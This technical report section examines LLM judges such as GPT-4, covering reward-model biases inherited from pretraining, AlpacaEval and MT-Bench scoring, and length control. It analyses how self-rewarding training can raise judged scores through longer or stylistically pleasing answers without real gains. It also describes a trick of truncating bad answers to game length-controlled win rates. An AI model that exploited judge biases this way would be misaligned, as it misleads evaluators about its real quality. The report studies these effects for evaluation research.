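Raters' stylistic preferences are the easiest to imagine carrying over to a judge. If raters reward a confident tone, tidy formatting or long answers, the model learns to write that way and may also favor such answers when judging. But *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), which breaks preferences down into separate features of a text, reports that in summarizing, giving helpful answers and answering questions about documents, models' preferences differed substantially from people's when the models wrote and matched them closely when they evaluated. A judge's own writing is therefore a poor guide to what it prefers when evaluating. The close match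 in evaluation is compatible with raters' preferences influencing the verdict, though it could also come from pretraining.

Raters' choices can also teach a model what "helpful" means, and those choices depend on the raters' instructions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Constitutional AI*, which introduced Anthropic's method of training a model on AI judgements guided by written principles. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers chose the more harmless of two responses to a harmful request, without being told to avoid evasive ones. Bai and colleagues think the preference models trained on those choices probably learned to reward evasiveness. For the new paper, they told evaluators to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that explained its objection. They measured a smaller gap in harmlessness between two kinds of RLHF model than in the earlier work,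 and they attribute the difference to the new instruction. A judge trained using the older labels could apply the older standard whenever a prompt asks for the more harmless answer without defining "harmless".

Learning to follow instructions can make a judge rely less on its raters' tastes. A base model may continue a grading instruction as if it were part of a web page, while a model trained to follow instructions will usually return a verdict in the required form. The prompt writer's criteria then have more influence on the outcome. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) notes that language-model judges rely heavily on how researchers design their prompts. When Yuan and colleagues compared two grading instructions on the same model, its agreement with human rankings differed greatly between them. More precise criteria leave a judge less room to fall back on what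 its raters liked, whereas a prompt such as "Which response is better?" leaves the criteria almost entirely open.

### The same labels on different base models

A reward model usually begins as a language model modified to output a single score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built from different language models often acquire different preferences, even when trained on the same human labels.

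They first examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The prompts were 54 variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the corresponding question about the worst thing. The researchers compared the scores for words from a psychological dictionary that separates agency (words such as "success" and "skills") from communion (words such as "love" and "friends"). On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

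The difference extended to the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for a language model that trains against these scores. Among the top ten tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five for communion and none for agency. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 for communion and 2.33 for agency.

These ten models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

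To see whether more labels would close the gap, they trained further pairs of models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. That amount isn't always enough. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it remained distant from both others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though their training method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its preferences too.

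The controlled experiments began with instruction-tuned models, which Meta and Google had already adapted with their own data, so the inherited difference could partly reflect earlier human feedback rather than pretraining. To address this, Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions assign to the same words and found the same split between agency and communion. The difference therefore existed before instruction tuning, which may have enlarged or reduced it.

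The study's one-word answers are also very different from a page of advice, but the researchers cite earlier work in which longer responses showed similar patterns. They found that the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters, so a judge as large as GPT-4 would not obviously be less affected.

### From reward models to prompted judges

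Reward models and prompted judges evaluate responses differently. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, notes that reward models score each response separately, whereas pairwise judges see both at once. A prompted judge also receives written criteria and may reason before it decides. The reward-model experiment, which used 100,000 comparisons, therefore does not show how many labels would remove the influence of pretraining from GPT-4, or whether GPT-4 favours agency or communion.

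Christian and colleagues' general finding applies to a prompted judge such as GPT-4 better than their numbers do. Every label used to train a reward model acts directly on its score, so human labels have the best chance there of overriding what the model learned earlier. If the starting model still affects a reward model's scores, it should affect a prompted judge's verdicts at least as much, because the raters' labels influence those verdicts only through generalization. This argument could fail if OpenAI used far more labels than Christian and colleagues did, or if its raters ranked answers to many judging tasks. Neither the number of labels nor the number of judging tasks is public.

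The fine-tuned judges that *JudgeBench* tests, such as PandaLM and JudgeLM, fall between the two types. They are language models trained further on examples of judging, taken either from crowdsourced preferences or from GPT-4's judgements. The labels in these examples directly train the judges' verdicts, so the reward-model results apply to them more closely. A judge trained on GPT-4's judgements also inherits whatever mixture of pretraining and human feedback produced them.

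### Base models as judges

Testing a model as a judge before it has received any preference training separates the two influences more directly. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 with 438 pairs of assistant responses, for which researchers at Anthropic had decided which response was more helpful, honest and harmless. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored the responses, while language models answered the same comparisons as multiple-choice questions. Language models with 52 billion parameters did almost as well as the preference models when they reasoned step by step, and the trend suggested that larger ones would match them.

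The paper then used a pretrained model's verdicts for training. Bai and colleagues gave the model two responses to a harmful request, along with one of 16 written principles and a few worked examples, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. These probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and using them as labels worked much better than converting them into firm choices. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained with this preference model less harmful than assistants trained on human labels of harm. A base model can evidently judge harmfulness well enough to be useful, at least when people write its principles and examples.

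In another version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues switched to a judge trained with RLHF for helpfulness because it typically wrote better reasoning. The resulting assistant was slightly less harmful and seemed slightly less helpful. Because the judge's training, prompt and use of reasoning all changed together, the result does not show what RLHF contributed.

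More recent evidence suggests that a base model may be able to judge helpfulness well, even though ordinary prompting fails to bring this ability out. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3 70B to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and compared its choices with the majority vote of four people. Even with a carefully optimized prompt, the base model's accuracy was often no better than chance on this and two other tasks. Taken alone, this result would suggest that nearly all of a judge's skill comes from later training.

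The researchers then had the model label a set of comparisons itself. Their method searches for labels $y_i$ on the examples $x_i$ that maximize

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The sum is high when the base model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model already has. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly chooses an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the others, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if $U$ rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers $U$, to avoid getting stuck early.

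The base model judged helpfulness and harmlessness better with these labels than with crowdsourced human labels. It also far outperformed commercial chat models, which had been through extensive preference training. On TruthfulQA, the same method matched training on the correct labels. This suggests that preference training can improve a score by bringing out knowledge a base model already has, which may help explain GPT-4's large gain on TruthfulQA after RLHF.

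Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method would fail. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The base model, told only to find the better poem, did no better than chance. Pretraining can supply a widely shared notion of a good answer, but a model needs labels or instructions to learn an arbitrary preference. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's raters would have contributed most where their tastes or instructions differed from what the pretraining text suggested.

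Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then used it to train a chat assistant. On average the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus provided the scores, so this comparison also relied on a company's trained judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the labelling method to moral judgements. A reward model trained without human labels reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of its human-supervised equivalent.

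These results don't rule out all influence from human feedback. By the time Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, answers from chat assistants had spread across the web, and a base model could have learned some of the raters' preferences from them. This is less of a concern for GPT-4, whose pretraining text mostly ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The test labels also came from people, so agreement with them helps show where a judge's knowledge of human preferences comes from, but not whether those preferences are right.

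### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies compares judges that differ only in preference training. The chat models in Wen and colleagues' comparison had also received other kinds of fine-tuning, and the base model needed a special procedure to perform well. Other work on judges does not use base models as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), for example, used nine instruction-tuned judges from four model families and included base models only among the models being judged. A cleaner comparison may exist, but none was found for this report.

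With open models, researchers could turn one pretrained model into four judges. The first would have no further training, and the second would have supervised fine-tuning on example answers that nobody had selected by preference. The third would receive the same fine-tuning and then DPO on human preference labels. The fourth would train on the same pairs with the winners chosen at random, to reveal any effect of the extra training alone. All four would see the same worked examples and each pair of answers in both orders. Researchers would read the verdicts from the probabilities of "A" and "B", as Bai and colleagues did, so that a base model wouldn't lose points for poor formatting.

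The judges would then compare answers from successive self-rewarding models with a fixed baseline. Suppose $M_3$'s win rate is 8 points higher than $M_1$'s under the judge with only supervised fine-tuning, and 10 points higher under the judge trained on human preference labels. If the gap is also 8 points under the random-label judge, the human labels account for 2 points of the reported improvement. Repeating this with two pretrained models and two sets of labels would show whether the verdicts depend on the labels or the pretrained model, which is Christian and colleagues' question applied to prompted judges.

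Planting a preference in the human feedback would test whether preferences learned from rated answers carry over to a model's verdicts. In one version of the labels, raters' choices would favour answers with a harmless quirk, such as a mention of the sun, but only in ordinary chat. If the trained model later favoured that quirk when judging other models' answers, the preference could have come only from the labels, and its strength would show how much of the raters' taste a judge passes on. Only OpenAI has the checkpoints and preference data to run such a test on GPT-4.

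## How AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores are computed and how well they match people

Anyone can measure how often GPT-4's verdicts match people's, even though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of those verdicts comes from human raters and how much from pretraining. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are trusted because of such measurements. Most of the measurements, however, compare models from different developers, while the argument for self-rewarding training depends on comparing successive versions of one model.

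### From verdicts to scores

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers to the 805 instructions and also acts as the judge, so it compares each tested answer with one of its own. It sees the two answers in random order and names the better one with a single token. The software reads the probabilities behind that token, so a verdict can take any value from 0 to 1. The win rate is the average verdict:

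$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the probability that the judge prefers $z_m$. A model that narrowly lost every comparison, with $f = 0.4$ each time, would still have a win rate of 40%, so the win rate is only roughly the share of prompts on which a model wins.

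MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies out of 10, without comparing it to a baseline, and the score is the mean grade.

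That mean can hide large differences between categories. In Yuan and colleagues' results, $M_3$'s 7.25 combines 4.17 for mathematics, coding and reasoning with 9.10 for the other five categories. $M_1$ had scored 3.83 and 8.55, so both groups improved, but $M_3$ was close to the maximum in only one of them. The baseline model, fine-tuned only on the human-written answers, scored 6.85 overall, slightly more than $M_1$. $M_3$ therefore gained 0.40 points over the baseline, compared with 0.47 over $M_1$.

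### Human choices behind the scores

People wrote or collected the questions, wrote the judge's instructions and decided which judge to use. Zheng and colleagues designed the MT-Bench questions by hand. AlpacaEval's documentation lists five existing datasets as the sources of its instructions, including Open Assistant, which also supplied the seed data for the self-rewarding models. Those models were therefore trained on imitations of prompts from one of AlpacaEval's sources. This could help them against models trained on other material, though it would help all three versions of the self-rewarding model.

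AlpacaEval's developers cite 20,000 human annotations in support of their judge. Sixteen crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied about 17,700 of them by comparing answers from 22 models with a common baseline. The developers also collected four judgements on each of another 650 pairs. They tried many combinations of model and prompt on these pairs, and recommended judges that agreed well with people, gave stable verdicts and did not favour long answers too strongly. Human preference labels therefore helped select the judge, much as they had helped Yuan and colleagues select their grading instructions.

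According to the documentation, the crowd workers who supplied these labels tended to favour length and lists over factual accuracy, and 16 people cannot represent everyone's preferences. When one answer was clearly longer, the workers chose it 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge chose it 68%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark at first had no correction for length because people had biases similar to the judge's. The developers changed their minds after seeing how far a model could raise its score by writing more, which they thought would not have worked as well on human readers.

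### Agreement on single comparisons

On the 650 pairs, AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, slightly less often than the judge. But a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time. The judge beat that rule by only 7 points, and part of its agreement may come from the same preference for length.

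Zheng and colleagues found much higher agreement. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The familiar claim of over 80% agreement comes from these figures, which exclude ties. A case also counted as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Excluding ties removes about a third of the votes, presumably the hard cases.

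The choice of models also made the task easier. The six ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no fine-tuning, to GPT-4 itself. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement separately for each pair of models. Excluding ties, it rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. Comparisons between versions of the same model usually fall at the lower end of that range.

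Newer judges have not settled the matter. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three of them with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. Its results include Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each judge gives each verdict. According to *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27 because more of its agreement would be expected by chance. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 50.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. We therefore can't infer much about one strong judge from a validation result for another on the same task.

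Human agreement is sometimes so low that it makes a poor standard. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a study of argument quality with 288 participants, in which a language-model judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority vote varies less than one person's opinion. In a fairer test, the researchers left out one person at a time and estimated an 84.1% probability that the judge matched the remaining people at least as well as that person did. The judge was a good substitute for a participant, but the participants often disagreed with each other.

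*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that a judge's high agreement with people is meaningless if they have no real opinion about the content and answer only because someone asked. It recommends checking whether verdicts change with the wording of the question, and separating assessments that people and judges share from errors they share.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the 2023 studies of GPT-4 as a judge do not establish whether smaller models running on a researcher's own machine are as reliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two such smaller models whose verdicts were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel, which can happen when a judge has a strong bias.

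### Agreement on rankings

The other common form of validation compares whole rankings of models. Its usual standard is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Researchers then calculate the Spearman correlation between the Arena's ranking of $n$ models and a benchmark's ranking:

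$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between Chatbot Arena and the raw AlpacaEval win rates of 38 models. Adjusting the win rates for answer length raised the correlation to 0.98, an improvement that is suggestive but not certain (p = 0.07). The researchers call the Arena a "silver standard" because its users may also reward surface features.

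LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, found a weaker match among the best models. Its *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports correlations of 90.8% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 91.3% for MT-Bench across 20 top models from April 2024. Lower correlations are unsurprising because the comparison leaves out weak models, which are easy to rank.

LMSYS also argues that rank correlation makes benchmarks look too good because it ignores the uncertainty in each score. Its alternative measure considers only pairs of models that Chatbot Arena can separate with confidence. A benchmark scores +1 for confidently putting a pair in the same order as Chatbot Arena, −1 for confidently reversing it and 0 if it cannot separate the two. Length-controlled AlpacaEval averaged 81.2% on this measure and MT-Bench only 26.1%. MT-Bench rarely reversed a pair, but it could separate only 22.6% of all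 pairs with confidence. LMSYS was introducing a competing benchmark, Arena-Hard, which came first with 89.1%. Even so, MT-Bench has only 160 grades per model, so it could be expected to miss small differences.

### Successive versions of one model

A benchmark with a correlation of 0.98 can still do poorly on close comparisons. Suppose a benchmark divided the Arena's 38 models into 19 neighbouring pairs and got the order of every pair wrong. Each model would be out by one place, so $\sum d_i^2 = 38$, and the correlation would still be 0.996. The correlation mainly measures whether a benchmark puts strong models near the top and weak ones near the bottom, which is a different task from comparing $M_2$ with $M_1$.

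A judge that correctly ranks models from different developers can still misjudge successive versions of a self-rewarding model. Among models from different developers, the stronger model tends to be more accurate, more thorough and better organized, so a judge that scored only thoroughness could rank them well. Self-rewarding training, however, moves each version towards whatever the previous version graded highly. If those grades overrate thoroughness, answers can become more thorough without becoming more accurate, and the same judge will report an improvement.

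Dubois and colleagues describe the same problem when developers optimize their models for a benchmark. A feature such as length may predict human preferences at first but stop predicting them once developers start exploiting it.

Validating the judge for successive versions of a model would require people to vote on pairs of answers from $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, with enough votes to detect the differences between those versions. Yuan and colleagues' small human comparison is closer to such a test than any correlation with Chatbot Arena.

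### Longer answers in the main example

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the three self-rewarding models' answers got longer as their win rates rose. The lengths are apparently measured in characters, the usual unit for this benchmark.

| Model | Win rate | Mean answer length | Length relative to GPT-4 Turbo's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 9.94% | 1,092 | 53% |
| $M_2$ | 15.38% | 1,552 | 76% |
| $M_3$ | 20.44% | 2,552 | 125% |

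The rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. Even if every verdict were a plain win or loss, 805 prompts would give a standard error of about 1.1 points for $M_1$ and 1.4 points for $M_3$, far less than the 10.5 points between them. When GPT-4 compared the versions directly on 256 other prompts, $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, while $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. GPT-4 may have preferred the later answers partly for their length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

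Asking a model for more detail can raise its AlpacaEval win rate without any training. Dubois and colleagues gave several models the AlpacaEval instructions with a request to be concise, with no added request, and with a request for as much detail as possible. In that order, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had win rates of 9.4%, 15.8% and 23.2%, and Claude 2.1 had 9.2%, 15.7% and 24.4%. The self-rewarding models' 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% cover a slightly smaller range. A rise of this size on raw AlpacaEval is therefore no evidence of a more capable model unless something else rules out verbosity. The match between the two sets of results is a coincidence, and it does not prove that length produced the self-rewarding gains.

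### How length control works

To estimate a length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}\big(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)\big)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the tested model's general advantage over the other model. The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, then applies the tanh function so that further increases in length have less and less effect. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how much length matters for the tested model. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m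 - \psi_b$ lets difficulty affect the two models differently.

To remove the effect of length, the method sets the middle term to zero and averages the predictions again:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that $\phi_{m,b} = 1$, the instruction term is zero, and all of a model's answers differ from the baseline's by the same scaled amount.

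| Invented model | General advantage, $\theta_m - \theta_b$ | Scaled length difference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short answers | −1.5 | −1 | 9.4% | 18.2% |
| B: longer answers, no better | −1.5 | +0.5 | 26.2% | 18.2% |
| C: longer and better answers | −1.2 | +0.5 | 32.3% | 23.1% |

For model A, the length term is $\tanh(-1) = -0.76$, so the raw prediction is $\sigma(-2.26)$, or 9.4%. Without that term, the controlled prediction is $\sigma(-1.5)$, or 18.2%. Models A and B differ only in length, but the raw win rate almost triples from A to B, while the controlled rate stays the same. From A to C, the raw rate rises by 23 percentage points and the controlled rate by 5.

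Length control works less neatly on real data, as Dubois and colleagues' experiment with concise and detailed answers shows. For the open model Mixtral, it almost removed the effect of the three requests, changing raw win rates of 13.7%, 18.3% and 24.6% to 23.0%, 23.7% and 23.2%. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the controlled rates still rose, from 21.6% to 30.2% and then 33.8%. The concise answers may have left out things a reader would want, or the formula may have missed part of the bias.

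The regression estimates how much more often longer answers won, but not why, so it cannot separate these explanations. If they won because they contained more useful information, length control removes some real quality from the score along with the bias. LMSYS found signs that detail matters more than length alone. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to be "chatty" lengthened its answers by about 10% but raised its score only from 23.2 to 23.9. Asking for thorough, detailed explanations lengthened them by 28% and raised the score to 29.9.

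Length control can also create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones intact, so that the regression would treat the losses as an effect of length. When GPT-4's answers were altered this way, its win rate was 3.7% before length control and 25.9% after. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%.

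### Length-controlled results for self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues' main results contain only raw win rates. AlpacaEval added length control on 12 March 2024, about two months after introducing the version Yuan and colleagues used. It is unclear whether anyone later published length-controlled rates for $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. The software can apply the regression to stored verdicts, so anyone who has them could calculate these rates without running the judge again.

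Length control would probably lower $M_3$'s win rate, judging by its effect on other models. It raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2% and that of Claude 2 from 17.2% to 28.2%. Both models gave answers about as long as $M_1$'s. Two open models with answers about as long as $M_3$'s fell by 3.5 and 4.9 points. If length control affected $M_3$ as it did these two, $M_3$ would end up well below Claude 2 and this version of GPT-4, both of which it had beaten on raw win rate.

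The effect on the rise from $M_1$ to $M_3$ is harder to predict. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a raw win rate close to $M_1$'s gained 10 points, and a similar gain for $M_1$ would cancel the whole improvement. Some weaker models with short answers gained at most a point or two, and a gain that small for $M_1$ would leave much of the improvement in place. Each model has its own length coefficient, so the effect can't be determined without the actual verdicts.

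*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides better evidence, though for a different starting model. It limited length during training by changing how the loop chooses its preference pairs. The winner was the shortest answer in a top band of scores, rather than the highest-scoring answer, and the loser was the longest answer in a bottom band. For example, if a prompt's answers score between 2 and 4 and each band covers 40% of that range, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least 3.2 and the loser is the longest scoring at most 2.8.

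With this rule, answers stayed close to 2,000 characters, about as long as the baseline's. The table starts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on the judging examples. It then compares four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training with four rounds of meta-rewarding, in which the model also learns from evaluating its own grades.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
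|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.10% | 25.47% | 1,943 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 27.12% | 26.93% | 1,983 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 35.37% | 35.49% | 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 27.62% | 27.85% | 1,949 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 39.45% | 39.44% | 2,003 |

The controlled rate rose by 10 points with self-rewarding and 14 points with meta-rewarding, while the answers grew by only about 3%, too little to explain the gains. Self-rewarding training can therefore raise the scores GPT-4 gives a model without making its answers much longer, at least if the model has already had Meta's instruction tuning. The gain on Arena-Hard was smaller. Meta-rewarding raised the score from 24.2% to 29.1%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score.

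Without the rule, the last round of self-rewarding training produced a model with a raw win rate of 36.1% and a length-controlled rate of 34.7%. With the rule's bands covering 30% of the range, the raw rate fell to 32.0% and the length-controlled rate rose to 35.8%, so the two metrics rank the models differently. In an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a Mistral instruct model trained without such a rule gained 12 points, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjusting for length.

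### Style and substance beyond length

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, but controlling for it does not control for the others. When only one of two answers contained a list, AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge chose the answer with the list 69% of the time, a slightly stronger preference than it had for longer answers. Tone and layout may have similar effects.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested whether gains in judged scores come with gains in world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned from the base model on a different instruction dataset, before and after DPO. The judged scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. For the other three areas, they combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers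 into one average per area.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference training more than doubled the judged score in two of the three cases and raised it by half in the other. World knowledge fell every time, even as the judged score rose, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The only other substantial improvement was the Magpie model's 5-point gain on safety. The sizes of these changes are not strictly comparable, because a point of win rate is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. The experiment used one preference dataset and small models, and some alternatives to DPO did better.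 It also did not test AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, although both use GPT-4 in a similar role.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of their best-scoring model, the Magpie version after DPO. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, reduced it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and a factual error affects only one. Still, a reader who wanted correct information would be unlikely to prefer an answer with an important error to a shorter one without it.

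Their other main argument is weaker. They asked judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities alongside an overall score, and found that the style ratings almost perfectly predicted the overall score. But the same judge gave both, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating, rather than good style raising the overall score. Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score, at about 0.9.

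Zheng and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in 2023. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but raised its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 and probably people prefer. This can be a real improvement for a chat assistant, because a base model may have learned the answer but fail to present it usefully. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that self-rewarding training mainly helped their models make better use of knowledge they already had.

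## Whether such a judge can detect improvement beyond human judgement

Developers trust a judge because its verdicts match people's, but people sometimes prefer the worse answer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a chance to switch doors. Many readers would prefer an answer saying that switching makes no difference, although switching doubles the chance of winning. A judge that reproduced human preferences perfectly would pick the same wrong answer, and this would count as a success in a test of its agreement with people.

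If a model's judgement had surpassed that of its readers, it would disagree with them on the prompts where this judge gives the wrong verdict. The claim that human judgement doesn't limit the model's improvement therefore needs evidence from those prompts.

Suppose a judge compares three models' answers to 100 prompts with those of a fixed baseline and always agrees with the majority of readers. For each model, the majority is wrong about which answer is better on 20 prompts.

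| Invented model | Better and preferred | Better but not preferred | Preferred but not better | Neither | Judge's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 55 | 75 |

Models A and B get the same score, although B gives the better answer on 20 more prompts. Model C is B after another round of training, which replaced B's last five mistakes that readers liked with correct answers that they like less. C is the best of the three models but gets the lowest score.

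The judge can still detect improvement on most prompts, because readers recognize the better answer to them and a model that improves there will earn a higher score. The rise from $M_1$ to $M_3$ could be a real improvement of this kind.

Real judges also disagree with people. AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge differed from the human majority on about 31% of pairs, and it may have been right on some of them. But an agreement rate doesn't distinguish those cases from the judge's mistakes. The ceiling therefore applies to what an agreement rate can establish about a judge, and GPT-4 may be a better judge than its rate can show.

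Agreement with humans remains a common standard for newer judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them and put 27 in its top tier for human-like judgement. Its human annotators agreed with each other at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801, and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806. A judge that avoided the annotators' mistakes would have a lower kappa than one that shared them.

### The self-rewarding model as a judge

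The same limit applies to the claim that the self-rewarding model became a better judge. Its pairwise accuracy, which rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, measures how often it agrees with Open Assistant's human rankings, so a perfect score would mean reproducing all of them.

If the annotators had ranked the better reply first in 90% of pairs, a judge that always identified the better reply would score 90%, while one that copied all the annotators' rankings, including the mistakes, would score 100%. At 81.7%, $M_3$ may have become better at recognizing good replies, at predicting the annotators' tastes, or at both. The rise can show that the model moved closer to human judgement, but no score on this measure could show that the model had surpassed human judgement.

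The paper reports four other measures against the same rankings, and not all of them rise at every step. One is the share of replies given a perfect 5 that the annotators had ranked first. It rose from 41.5% for $M_1$ to 44.3% for $M_2$, then fell to 43.2% for $M_3$. This measure matters because the training loop uses the highest-scoring answer as the winner. With an average of 2.85 ranked replies per instruction, random choice would give about 35%. The evaluation set had only 541 examples, so the drop could be noise, as could the 1.3-point rise in pairwise accuracy from $M_2$ to $M_3$.

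These rankings are a better test of the lower ceiling that Yuan and colleagues describe, the one set by the seed data alone. $M_1$ learned to judge from those data, and $M_3$ agreed with held-out annotators slightly more often than $M_1$ did. A full test would still need a conventional reward model for comparison.

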